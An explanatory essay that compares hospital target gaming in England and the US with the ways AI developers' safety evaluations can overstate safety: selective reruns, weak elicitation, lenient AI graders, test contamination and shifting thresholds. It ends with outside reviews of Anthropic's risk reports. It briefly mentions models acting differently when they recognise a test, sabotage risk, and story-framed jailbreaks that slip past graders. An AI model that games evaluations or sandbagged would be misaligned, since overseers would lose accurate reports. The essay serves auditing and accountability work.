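From 2001 to 2005 the English health service gave its trusts, the local organisations that run hospitals and ambulances, an annual rating of zero to three stars. The ratings depended heavily on a few key targets. In the first year 12 hospital trusts received no stars, and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) points out that trusts supplied much of the data themselves and that nobody audited it systematically.

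Ambulance trusts had to reach 75% of "category A" calls (those that may be immediately life-threatening) within eight minutes. Only three trusts managed this in 2000–01, before ratings covered ambulances, but 26 of 31 did in 2004–05.

Inspectors from the Commission for Health Improvement examined exact ambulance response times in a study published in 2003, while the ratings were still running. Normally the number of responses falls unevenly as times get longer, with no sudden change at eight minutes. The inspectors found that staff in about a third of trusts had "corrected" times by hand, and the worst cases had a spike at eight minutes and too few responses just after it. Bevan and Hamblin explain that, for trusts with a clear break at eight minutes, the inspectors fitted a line to the number of responses between 7:01 and 8:00, used it to predict the number between 8:01 and 9:00, and compared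 the prediction with the record. Where they judged the break significant, the recorded number usually fell outside the 95% prediction interval. The distributions also helped to clear a trust that had a spike at every minute because staff were entering many times by hand and rounding them.

The inspectors estimated that the largest corrections improved a trust's result by at most 6%, while performance had improved by up to 20% since 1999. So most of the improvement in recorded times was probably real.

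The differences in how trusts defined an emergency are more worrying. Trusts put anywhere from under 10% to over 50% of calls in category A, and they disagreed about when to start timing the response. Staff at many trusts alleged that control rooms moved calls in or out of the category depending on whether an ambulance could arrive in time, though the inspectors found hard evidence of this only once. A later audit, in 2006, found that six of the 31 trusts had failed to record response times accurately, and that some had changed a call's category after the job was done.

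In 2007 auditors published a separate report on the former Wiltshire ambulance trust, where control room staff had changed the response times of nearly 600 category A calls between April 2005 and July 2006. Inspectors had named the trust as one of the worst offenders up to three years earlier. This case comes closest of these to plain falsehood, although the auditors also pointed to a culture in which managers' jobs depended on hitting targets.

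Emergency departments had to admit, transfer or discharge patients within four hours. The share of patients who stayed longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. Bevan and Hood collected examples of how hospitals reduced this share. Some made patients wait in ambulances outside until the department was confident of seeing them in time. Doctors reported that hospitals had brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while performance was being measured. Under a separate target, hospitals had to move emergency patients from a trolley to a bed within 12 hours, and some met this target by putting the trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

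Patients remembered longer waits than the hospitals recorded. In 2004–05, official figures showed that 96% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they were. The survey figure had been 69% two years earlier, so the service had probably improved, though the official figure was probably too high.

Waiting lists for planned treatment provide the clearest evidence that misreported figures can come from either error or deceit. National auditors reported in 2001 that nine trusts had wrongly adjusted their lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. The causes ranged from junior staff following an established but incorrect procedure to what appeared to be deliberate manipulation. In 2002, the Audit Commission spot-checked 41 trusts and found reporting errors in at least one indicator at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three.

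Some of the worst harm occurred without any false reporting. Eye clinics in Bristol met a target for new outpatients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients are thought to have lost their vision over two years as a result.

Even so, the improvement in waiting times was too large for gaming to explain all of it. The reported number of people in England waiting more than a year for hospital admission fell from 67,000 in March 1998 to 24 in March 2005. In *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (2006), Bevan and Hood add that the last round of spot checks, at 55 trusts, found that reporting errors did not undermine the national trends. They still regarded other kinds of gaming as an open question.

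Wales had the same ambulance target as England but no star ratings, and its response rate stayed at about 50% between 2001 and 2004. The Welsh government responded by lowering the target. In a 2010 study, Carol Propper and colleagues compared hospital waits in England and Scotland and found that the English targets reduced waiting times without diverting effort from less closely monitored care or leaving patients in worse health when they went home. This is strong evidence that targets can improve more than paperwork, though an average across hospitals can easily miss a disaster in one clinic.

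A systematic review cited in *National targets, process transformation and local consequences in an NHS emergency department* found that the four-hour target had not consistently improved clinical outcomes. The gains in speed also didn't last. The government reduced the requirement from 98% of patients to 95% in 2010, and the service has missed the lower target nationally since July 2015, according to *Why are there long waits at English emergency departments?*, which covers the period to 2019.

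### Readmissions and a longer form

The US Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, created in 2010, cuts Medicare payments to hospitals where more patients than expected return within 30 days. It first covered heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia. As in New York, a hospital can improve its results by recording more illness in its patients, because that raises the number of readmissions Medicare expects. Andrew Ibrahim and colleagues estimated in 2018 that nearly two-thirds of the fall in risk-adjusted readmissions for these conditions came from increases in recorded severity.

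Gaming probably doesn't explain all of that, because in January 2011 Medicare lengthened its claim form so that hospitals could list 24 secondary diagnoses instead of nine. *Association Between Medicare Policy Reforms and Changes in Hospitalized Medicare Beneficiaries' Severity of Illness* (Sukul, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) examined 48 million hospital stays from before and after the change. The average number of conditions recorded per patient jumped by 18.4% at that date, while patients' average age did not jump. The increase was almost the same for the conditions the programme penalised (17.7%) as for all others (17.9%). If hospitals had been padding their records to avoid the penalty, the increase should have been larger for the penalised conditions.

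The extra diagnoses also carried some real information. Sukul and colleagues measured how much recorded conditions helped predict who would return to hospital, using a score on which 50% is no better than a coin toss. Adding the conditions raised the score by 3.8 points before the form changed and by 4.7 points afterwards. Invented diagnoses would not have produced this small gain.

Another of their results looks more like selective effort. After hospitals qualified for federal payments for using electronic records, the number of recorded conditions rose for patients with penalised diagnoses and fell slightly for everyone else. Hospitals may have used the new systems to document illness most carefully where it helped their score. But a separate measure of severity, based on what Medicare pays for each stay, moved in the opposite direction.

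*Association between Medicare's Hospital Readmission Reduction Program and readmission rates across hospitals* found no greater improvement at hospitals with a larger share of Medicare patients for any of the three conditions, though one might expect it if the penalties had driven the fall in readmissions. But Medicare share is a rough guide to what a hospital stood to lose. In a 2021 study, Atul Gupta instead used differences in the expected penalty itself, and found that the programme did reduce readmissions and also deaths after heart attacks. Gupta attributed about half of the reduction in readmissions to better care and the rest to hospitals becoming more selective about which returning patients they admitted.

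Gupta's and Ibrahim's results are compatible. The longer form affected all hospitals at once, so it could account for much of the national fall in risk-adjusted rates, but it wouldn't explain why hospitals facing larger penalties reduced readmissions more. Changes in who gets readmitted are harder to judge. A doctor may be right to send a returning patient home or keep them under observation, neither of which counts as a readmission. Either choice improves the hospital's figure, even when the patient needed to be admitted.

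### Five recurring moves

Hospitals and ambulance trusts improved their numbers in much the same ways across these programmes:

- Reclassify the event. An infection caught in hospital becomes one the patient arrived with, or a trolley in a hallway becomes a bed.
- Change who is counted. A surgeon turns away a patient who is likely to die, and that death never enters the surgeon's record.
- Shift the timing. A patient waits in an ambulance so that the clock starts later, or a hospital brings in extra staff for the weeks that count.
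- Record more excuses. A hospital lists more risk factors for the same patients, so the same number of deaths or readmissions looks better than expected.
- Leave the event out. A hospital doesn't report an infection at all, as nursing homes have done with many serious falls.

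## How can a developer's safety result look better than the truth?

Hospitals and insurers improved their numbers mostly through choices that the rules left to them. An AI developer has even more of these choices, since it usually picks the test, runs it, grades the answers and decides what to publish. *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) lists 44 questionable practices in testing and reporting on machine learning systems. The list includes fabrication only for completeness. Leech and colleagues think many of the other practices can happen by accident, and they don't estimate how common any of the 44 is.

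Most of their examples involve someone who wants a high score on a test of ability. On a safety test, the good result may be a high score, as on a test of honesty, or a low one, as on a test of whether a model can help build a weapon.

### Choosing favourable tests

Developers can test most safety properties in several reasonable ways, and the choice of test can change the result a lot. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) gave five models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended formats and found that the format changed measured safety by about 5 to 20 percentage points. On questions about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), models scored 19.6 points better in the open-ended format. Some of the gap may come from the grading, because a script read the multiple-choice answers while an AI model judged the open-ended ones. Neither format is obviously the right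 one, so a developer that had tried both could defend publishing either result.

A safety result can also depend on which collection of harmful requests is used. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) tested the same model with requests from two public collections, using the same grader for both. The model failed to refuse 58.1% of attempts based on one collection and 42.8% of those based on the other. Differences in topic explain part of the gap, and the 11.4 points that remain after adjusting for topic could be due to chance. A reader who saw only one figure would not know that the other collection could produce such a different one.

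Developers can choose which results to report, much as each ambulance trust in England could decide which calls counted as life-threatening. Selective reporting can show up as a benchmark that appears in one system card but not the next, or as a result for only part of a benchmark, with no reason given for leaving out the rest. A missing benchmark is weak evidence by itself, because developers also drop tests that have become so easy that they no longer distinguish between models.

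### Repeating a test and reporting the best run

Chance affects every test result, and a developer that runs a test several times can publish the luckiest run. Suppose a model breaks its safety rules in 4% of cases, each run uses 600 prompts, and the pass mark is a violation rate of 3% or lower. The standard error, which measures how far a run typically lands from the true rate, is:

√(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 600) = 0.008, or 0.8 percentage points

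To pass, a run has to come out at least one point below the true value, which is 1.25 standard errors. By the normal approximation this happens about 11% of the time, so a developer that runs the test once will usually get the correct result, a fail. If it runs the test twice, the chance that at least one run passes rises to 20%. With ten independent runs, the chance that all of them fail is 0.894 to the tenth power, or about 33%, so the best of the ten passes about 67% of the time.

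If the developer instead averaged the ten runs, the standard error would shrink to about 0.25 points and the model would pass less than once in 10,000 attempts. The same ten runs can give a probable pass or a near-certain fail, depending on what the developer reports. The published result would be genuine either way, so this is selective reporting rather than falsehood.

The 67% assumes that each run draws new prompts. Runs on the same 600 prompts would vary less, because a model treats many prompts the same way every time. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested four small open models on 876 harmful prompts, using 20 combinations of random seed and temperature (which controls how random a model's answers are). Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one verdict across the 20 tries, and the rest received the same verdict every time. Some of the changes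 came from the AI model that graded the answers. Larger models may be more or less consistent.

The closest match in health care to rerunning a safety test for a better result is insurers' chart reviews, which added far more diagnoses than they removed. Reruns leave few traces in a system card, but readers can check whether the developer states how many runs it made and gives a margin of error. Across many reports, they can also look for too many results just inside the pass mark, as inspectors did with ambulance response times around the eight-minute mark.

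The best-documented example comes from Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a public leaderboard that measures popularity, not safety. People compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine each model's score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 variants there shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models in 2025. A developer could see how each variant did and publish only the score it preferred.

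Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. To measure the advantage, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

Arena replied that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margin of error. That is true, but a developer who publishes the better of two scores benefits from that error. Arena's objection to the size of the effect is stronger. Singh and colleagues give a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena points out that the result depends on how much variation they assumed. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, which disappears as new votes come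 in. Arena has its own reputation to protect, but its reasoning about new votes is sound.

Arena still lets developers test several variants of a model privately. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a score that began in private testing counts as preliminary until enough people have voted after the model's release. This guards quite well against choosing a variant that scored high by luck, because the variant has to score well again in new votes. A safety test could work the same way if the developer had to rerun it on new prompts after choosing a final model and publish the result whatever it was.

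### Weak elicitation

A developer benefits if its model does badly on a test for dangerous abilities. This reverses the usual incentive in AI research, where companies work hard to get the best score from their own models. A team that gives the model a plain prompt, no tools and one attempt may record a failure on a task that the model could complete with more help.

*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests models, describes ways testers can help a model perform better. They can write prompts that break a task into steps, provide a command line or internet access, generate several answers and keep the best, or have several copies of the model criticise each other's work. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in the computing used for training.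 A developer that skips these techniques could report much weaker abilities than its model has.

A low score is weaker evidence than a high one. A model that completes a dangerous task has shown that it can, but a failure may mean only that the testers did not find the right approach. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) therefore treats test results as lower bounds on ability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's abilities, without details of how testers elicited them, is a claim about only one test set-up.

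How much effort a developer should put into eliciting a model's capabilities is a matter of judgement. Under one safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the resources for elicitation should match those of the people who might misuse the model. The framework lists techniques such as fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) and giving the model tools. The reviewers rate it fairly highly for this but ask what resources the company assumes those people have and how much computing it uses for fine-tuning. Without these details, almost any amount of effort could satisfy the rule.

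A hospital that seldom tests for infections will report few of them, whether it is saving money or hoping not to find any. Similarly, a developer that does too little to draw out a model's abilities, a problem called weak elicitation, can report low scores for dangerous abilities. The clearest sign of this is that someone else gets a higher score on the same tests. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* describes how outside researchers repeated one developer's cybersecurity tests and raised the score on one set from 5% to 100%, although the model still did not have dangerous abilities. Readers can also be suspicious when a report leaves out the number of attempts or the tools available, or when the model failed for trivial reasons such as putting its answer in the wrong format.

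### Lenient grading

Most safety tests produce too many answers for people to read, so developers often use another AI model as the grader. Bin Safi tested how much the choice of grader matters. One small open model answered 900 prompts that tried to trick it into giving harmful information. Eight AI graders each classified the same 900 answers as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. The share classified as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%, depending on the grader.

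The lowest figures came from small graders, models that researchers can run cheaply on their own machines. They mostly put harmful answers in the evasion category, next to compliance. The grading instructions defined evasion partly as deflecting into fiction or a general overview, and many of the attacks asked for harmful instructions written as a story or historical account. The small graders apparently classified these answers by their form instead of their content.

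Checking how often two graders agree may not reveal that one of them is missing compliance. On a second set of 900 answers, one small grader agreed with the study's reference grader 78% of the time, but it found no compliance, while the reference grader found 128 cases. The two agreed so often because most of the answers were plain refusals. Bin Safi proposes publishing how many answers each grader put in each category. A reader who saw zero answers marked as compliance and 180 as evasion would then know to check the evasive answers by hand.

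The better graders may also be lenient. Human ratings of a sample from each set implied compliance rates of 27.1% and 28.2%, while the reference grader's rates on the same items were 16.5% and 14.9%. The samples were small, and the human ratings often differed from the grader's on which answers were evasive.

Graders can also overestimate how often attacks succeed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated graders' verdicts with people's on 6,442 answers and found that the graders substantially overestimated attack success. The two studies used different graders and attacks, so their results don't conflict. Together they suggest that an unchecked grader could be badly wrong in either direction, which would let a developer choose a grader that makes its result look better. Gringras found that replacing an AI grader with a simple search for refusal phrases would have created, reversed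 or overstated four of five findings.

Decisions made after grading can also change the result. Some answers in Bin Safi's study explained how to prevent the crime that the prompt asked about, and someone had to decide whether that was a refusal or an evasion. For one grader, this decision and two others raised the share of answers counted as non-refusals from 42.3% to 58.7%, though the answers were the same and the compliance rate barely changed. A developer could honestly publish either measure, and the two would give quite different impressions of how much these decisions mattered.

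An answer filed under evasion stays in the records but no longer counts against the developer, much as an infection recorded as present on admission doesn't count against the hospital. A developer that uses a poor grader without knowing it has made an honest error, but one that compares several graders and keeps the most lenient is reporting selectively.

### Training on test-like material

A model trained on a test's questions can do well on them without being better in general. This often happens by accident, because developers train models on huge numbers of web pages and many public tests are online. Leech and colleagues cite a coding test on which the score of Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra rose from 74.4% to 89.0% after a single exposure to the test. A developer can also rewrite the questions and train on the new versions, which gets past software that searches for exact copies.

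Training on questions similar to those in a test can raise a model's score even without access to the actual questions. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different shares of data from Chatbot Arena. Increasing that share from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI grader, so the gain may not carry over to the live leaderboard. This objection matters less for safety benchmarks, since many are also fixed sets of questions with automated grading.

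Leaked questions can make a model look safer than it is mainly in tests of refusal, honesty or bias. In a test for dangerous abilities, they would normally raise the score and make the model look more dangerous.

It can be hard to tell when such training is gaming, because developers make models safer partly by training them on examples of harmful requests with good responses, and these examples inevitably resemble the tests. What matters is whether the improvement extends to requests the model hasn't seen. Leech and colleagues also describe companies quietly training away specific embarrassing failures that have attracted attention, though they note that the evidence is anecdotal.

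Some English hospitals did something similar by bringing in extra staff for the weeks when inspectors measured waiting times, and their waits presumably lengthened again afterwards. In AI, the corresponding sign is a score that falls when someone rewords the questions or writes new ones of the same kind. An outsider with ordinary access to a released model can check for this if the developer has published enough detail to repeat the test.

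### Testing a different version or configuration

A developer may test one version of a model and release another, or test the released model in conditions that differ from its normal use. Most safety benchmarks question the model directly, while many products place it inside software that splits up tasks, adds instructions or passes work between several copies. Gringras compared direct questioning with three such setups. Two changed the average safety score by less than a point, but the third, which divides a question among several copies and combines their answers, lowered it by 7.3 points.

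This third arrangement often removed the multiple-choice options before the copies saw the question, so part of the drop came from changing the test. Models also varied widely around the average. On the sycophancy questions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did 16.8 points worse in this arrangement, while Meta's Llama 4 did 18.8 points better. A developer can't assume that a result from direct questions will hold in its products, or even predict whether it will get better or worse.

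A safety result can also mislead if the developer tests a model only with its safeguards on. In a test of weapons knowledge, for example, the model may simply refuse to answer, and the low score would then be little evidence of what someone who got past the safeguards could learn. Tests without safeguards measure what the model can do, and tests with them measure whether the safeguards work. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that companies should test each model both before and after they add safeguards, and observes that most report only one of the two.

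Meta's Llama 4 is also the best-known case of a mismatched version. Meta entered one model on Chatbot Arena and released a different one to the public. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta had interpreted their policy differently from what they expected. Meta's departing chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

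The scores were probably genuine, but Meta presented them in a way that made one model appear to have the strengths of several, which is at least selective reporting. LeCun's account suggests that it was deliberate, though he gave it as he was leaving to found his own company.

A safety result can mislead when the tested model differs from the one the public uses, just as a surgeon's published results can mislead when the surgeon turns away the riskiest patients. Signs of a mismatch may include a version name in the system card that doesn't match the product, or a score that outsiders can't reproduce. Leech and colleagues cite a study of 63 commercial AI services in which more than 60% changed substantially in performance over time. Companies can make such changes without altering the version name, so outsiders need some proof that the tested model is the one in use. Even a result from the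 right version can look better than the model's everyday behaviour, because models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

### Wording or moving a threshold

A developer can also make a model more likely to pass by loosening the pass mark. In the earlier example, a model with a true violation rate of 4% had an 11% chance of passing a single run with a pass mark of 3%. If the developer moves the mark to 5%, the chance rises to 89%, with no change to the model or the test.

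Vague wording can have the same effect without any visible change. A rule that requires extra safeguards when a model gives "significant" help with a weapon lets the company decide what counts as significant after it has seen the result. A company can also decide which models a rule covers, as xAI did when it decided that its honesty threshold did not apply to a coding model. English hospitals similarly stretched a definition when they put trolleys in hallways and called them beds.

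Some changes to thresholds and tests are defensible. Developers wrote many of their thresholds before they had much experience with the tests, and a company should replace a test if it learns that the test measures the wrong thing. Timing is the best clue to whether a change is defensible. Outsiders can judge a new threshold on its merits if the company publishes it, with reasons, before testing the next model. But if the change appears together with a result that would have failed under the old rule, they have good reason to suspect that the result prompted it. Outsiders can check the timing using dated copies of each safety framework, but companies don't always preserve them.

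Leech and colleagues recommend preregistration, in which researchers publish their planned analysis before they see the data. The plan would specify the test, the number of runs, the grading rules and the threshold. Preregistration would not help much with weak elicitation, because a developer can preregister a test that puts very little effort into eliciting the model's capabilities.

### Publishing late or not at all

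The simplest way to deal with an unfavourable result is to leave it out. Leech and colleagues call this the file drawer problem, and say it can distort the overall picture even if every published study is flawless. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* notes that some developers have said they tested for a danger without publishing what they found. Hospitals could similarly leave out infections by not recording them.

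A late report is less serious but can still mislead. If a system card comes out weeks after the model, customers and officials must make their first decisions without it, and the developer can use the time to rerun tests that went badly. A delay may also have ordinary causes, such as unfinished tests or a review of sensitive details. Release dates and report dates are public, so outsiders can at least measure the delay.

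Unpublished results are harder to trace because a reader has to notice that something is missing. A missing risk category may mean that the developer found something worrying, or that it ran no test. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports by developers and outside testers from 2023 to 2025, rating each from 0 to 2 on how fully it described different parts of the work. The reports did fairly well on what was evaluated, averaging 1.25, but averaged only 0.35 on the testers' access and resources and 0.15 on how the testers were chosen and paid. These scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the tests, but a reader who doesn't know what access the testers had or who selected them will struggle to judge whether a test was thorough.

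Under Arena's rules, nobody can stop a test of a publicly released model once it has started, and Arena publishes the score when the test is complete. This is only a partial remedy, because developers can still withdraw unreleased models, including the private variants they choose from.

### Repairing a metric that scores equivalent items differently

Some gaming is possible because a metric scores equally harmful things differently. Medicare's paired diagnosis codes had a similar flaw. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, show mathematically how an auditor can fix this kind of flaw. They study recommender systems, the software that decides which posts or videos a platform shows each user, and they use synthetic data.

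Suppose a regulator wants to limit how much harmful material a platform shows to children. An automated detector scores each item from 0 to 1, and the platform passes if the average score of everything it shows stays within an audit budget, such as 0.20. The same harmful video can appear with different captions or thumbnails, and the detector may recognise one version but miss another. The platform can then lower its average and pass by showing the version with the lower score, even though children see as much harmful material as before.

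Burnat and Davidson's repair is to group equivalent versions into a class and give every version the highest score in its class. Their main example has four harmless items and three classes of harmful ones:

| Harmful class | Original version's score | Altered version's score | Score of both after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| Second | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Third | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.90 |

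The repair lets the auditor calculate a ceiling on harm, meaning the largest share of harmful material that a platform could show and still pass:

highest possible harmful share = audit budget ÷ lowest score that any harmful item can receive

Before the repair, the lowest score for a harmful item is 0.10, so the ceiling on the share of harmful material is 0.20 ÷ 0.10 = 2.0, or 200%, which sets no limit at all. A platform could fill its whole feed with the altered version from the second class and still pass easily, with an average score of 0.10. After the repair, every harmful item scores at least 0.85, so the ceiling falls to 0.20 ÷ 0.85 = 0.235. A platform that passes can then show at most 23.5% harmful material, whichever versions it chooses.

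Using the average score in each class would also stop the platform from gaining by switching versions. But the average can give an item a lower score than the detector gave it, and in this example it raises the ceiling to 0.421. Burnat and Davidson prove that using the highest score in each class is the smallest correction that treats equivalent items alike and never lowers any item's score. This is because a score shared by all versions must be at least as high as the highest original score to avoid lowering any of them.

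The repair depends on the auditor grouping and labelling the items correctly. If some items in a class labelled harmless are really harmful, the platform can concentrate on those. Burnat and Davidson therefore add the possible labelling error to the ceiling. In another of their examples, an error of up to 0.18 raises the ceiling from 0.222 to 0.402. They insist on limiting the error for each item, because a platform could still seek out the few mislabelled items when the average error is low.

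In 500 randomly generated examples, a platform that maximised its own benefit showed only harmful material under the original metric, and 11.6% harmful material on average under the repaired one. The researchers designed these examples to have low-scoring altered versions and correct groupings, so the figures illustrate the mechanism but don't predict results on a real platform.

The repair also leaves several routes open:

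- The platform can lobby over the rules, including which items count as equivalent and how large the audit budget is.
- It can create new versions of an item that the published classes don't cover.
- Someone can mislabel harmful items as harmless.
- The platform can manipulate the detector itself, so that it misses harmful items.
- Users can coordinate their feedback to influence what the system recommends.
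- The auditor can draw an unrepresentative sample.
- Harmful material can move to another platform.

A developer could apply the same idea to a safety test by grouping different wordings of the same harmful request and giving the whole group its worst result. The developer would then gain nothing from choosing the wordings that its model handles best. But the rule fails if the grader misses every harmful answer in a group. With the small grader that found no compliance in 900 answers, the test would still show none.

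## What have outside reviews of developers' published safety claims found?

Few outsiders have compared a developer's published safety claims with the evidence behind them. The most detailed comparisons so far come from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. METR reviewed claims by Anthropic, which agreed to share unpublished material, so the faults it found don't mean that other developers' reports are better.

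### A speed-up just below two

Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the two conditions for reaching it in the version that took effect in July 2026. First, Anthropic must observe or expect its models' overall capabilities improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the work. Second, it must be plausible that the speed-up comes from AI doing the research rather than from faster growth in computing power or other resources.

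In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

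METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which it describes as an early warning.

Anthropic's public sentence accurately described its central estimate, and the company had some reason to think the true figure was even lower. But readers of the public version couldn't know how close the estimate was to the threshold, or that Anthropic thought the true figure might already be over it. Anthropic's judgement about the number was defensible, but it reported its doubts about that number selectively. xAI's honesty score of 49% was just as close to its limit of 50%, but xAI published the score.

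The available measurements were also much too rough to separate 1.97 from 2. METR then estimated Anthropic's pace as of October 2026. By Brinsa's account, most of the team concluded that, on tasks with clear instructions and gradable results, it was about twice the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The main published evidence is a composite score from many benchmarks, which rose about 1.9 times as fast as before. The confidence interval for that ratio runs from 1.5 to 2.8 and covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of them fitted the data about equally well.

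The size of the measured speed-up also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's threshold refers to the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, while METR compared recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR acknowledged that Anthropic had progressed relatively slowly for a stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was. The speed-up might be smaller if measured against the fastest earlier pace. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, read the published findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

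METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, defended the redactions as protecting commercially sensitive details, but accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, though he said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

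In the same week, Anthropic told investors in a stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected rather than what it had observed from current models. That is consistent with a policy that counts expected progress. It also makes the August sentence less reassuring, because a company whose pace is close to 2 and still rising can meet the threshold before its measured pace reaches 2.

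Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more about six weeks before METR's assessment came out. The risk report may have used a slightly different measure. Still, "at least 1.5" and "just below 2" can both be true, and they give quite different impressions of how near the threshold was. Mowshowitz also notes that the data on released models alone could be read as a single jump, after which progress continued at its old rate. That reading became much harder to defend once METR added unreleased models.

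### A sound conclusion on weak evidence

METR had already criticised the section on automated research in Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026. In that section, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Its evidence included a survey about how its staff used the model.

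In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that the survey provided little information about the overall level of risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. In its summary, Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. This looks like an honest error, but a single answer can affect the results of such a small survey.

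METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the report. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating one. The claim was therefore probably true, but Anthropic had not shown that it was. None of the usual explanations for an inflated number quite fits this case, because the problem was that Anthropic concluded too much from its survey.

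METR wrote a second review to cover changes that Anthropic planned to make to the public report. The updated version of METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still says that the report does not adequately support its conclusion. METR also recommended running a larger survey with finer answer options and gathering other kinds of evidence that would give earlier warning of progress.

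One of METR's criticisms was that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely. A few months later, the main question about the August report was how large that partial speed-up had become.

Outside review was more favorable to another claim about the same model, which came from Anthropic's separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. Sabotage here means harm that the model itself might cause by working against the people using it. METR (2026) agreed that this risk was "very low but not negligible", though it had reservations about some of the supporting claims. METR drew on outside research, unpublished evidence from Anthropic, and its own measurements of how long a software task the model could complete. Some of that evidence existed before the review began, which made it harder for Anthropic to influence.

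METR's October review of the August risk report's section on misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) drew on less material. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. A reviewer with only the report can notice a conclusion that doesn't follow from the evidence presented, but could easily miss a mistake in the underlying data, such as the miscounted survey answer.

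Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing the October review or redacted any part of it. It made no redactions, and in response to its comments METR changed some wording and minor points of method but none of its conclusions. Still, if developers can block reviews, the published ones may be more favourable on average than all those commissioned, just as the best of ten test runs looks better than the average.

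### How often do outsiders repeat the tests?

Outside reviewers can assess a developer's argument without rerunning its tests. In September 2026, METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026). It based its assessment mainly on material Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also had ten business days to run its own tests on the model, with access to the model's visible reasoning.

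METR used that time for a few tests of its own choosing. In one, the model had to carry out open-ended research and write a report. Another was a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model quickly. These tests could have exposed a large mistake in Anthropic's overall picture of the model, but METR did not try to reproduce the 212 scores, so the tests could not show whether any particular score was right. Anthropic could also edit the summary, although METR approved the final text and was not paid for the work.

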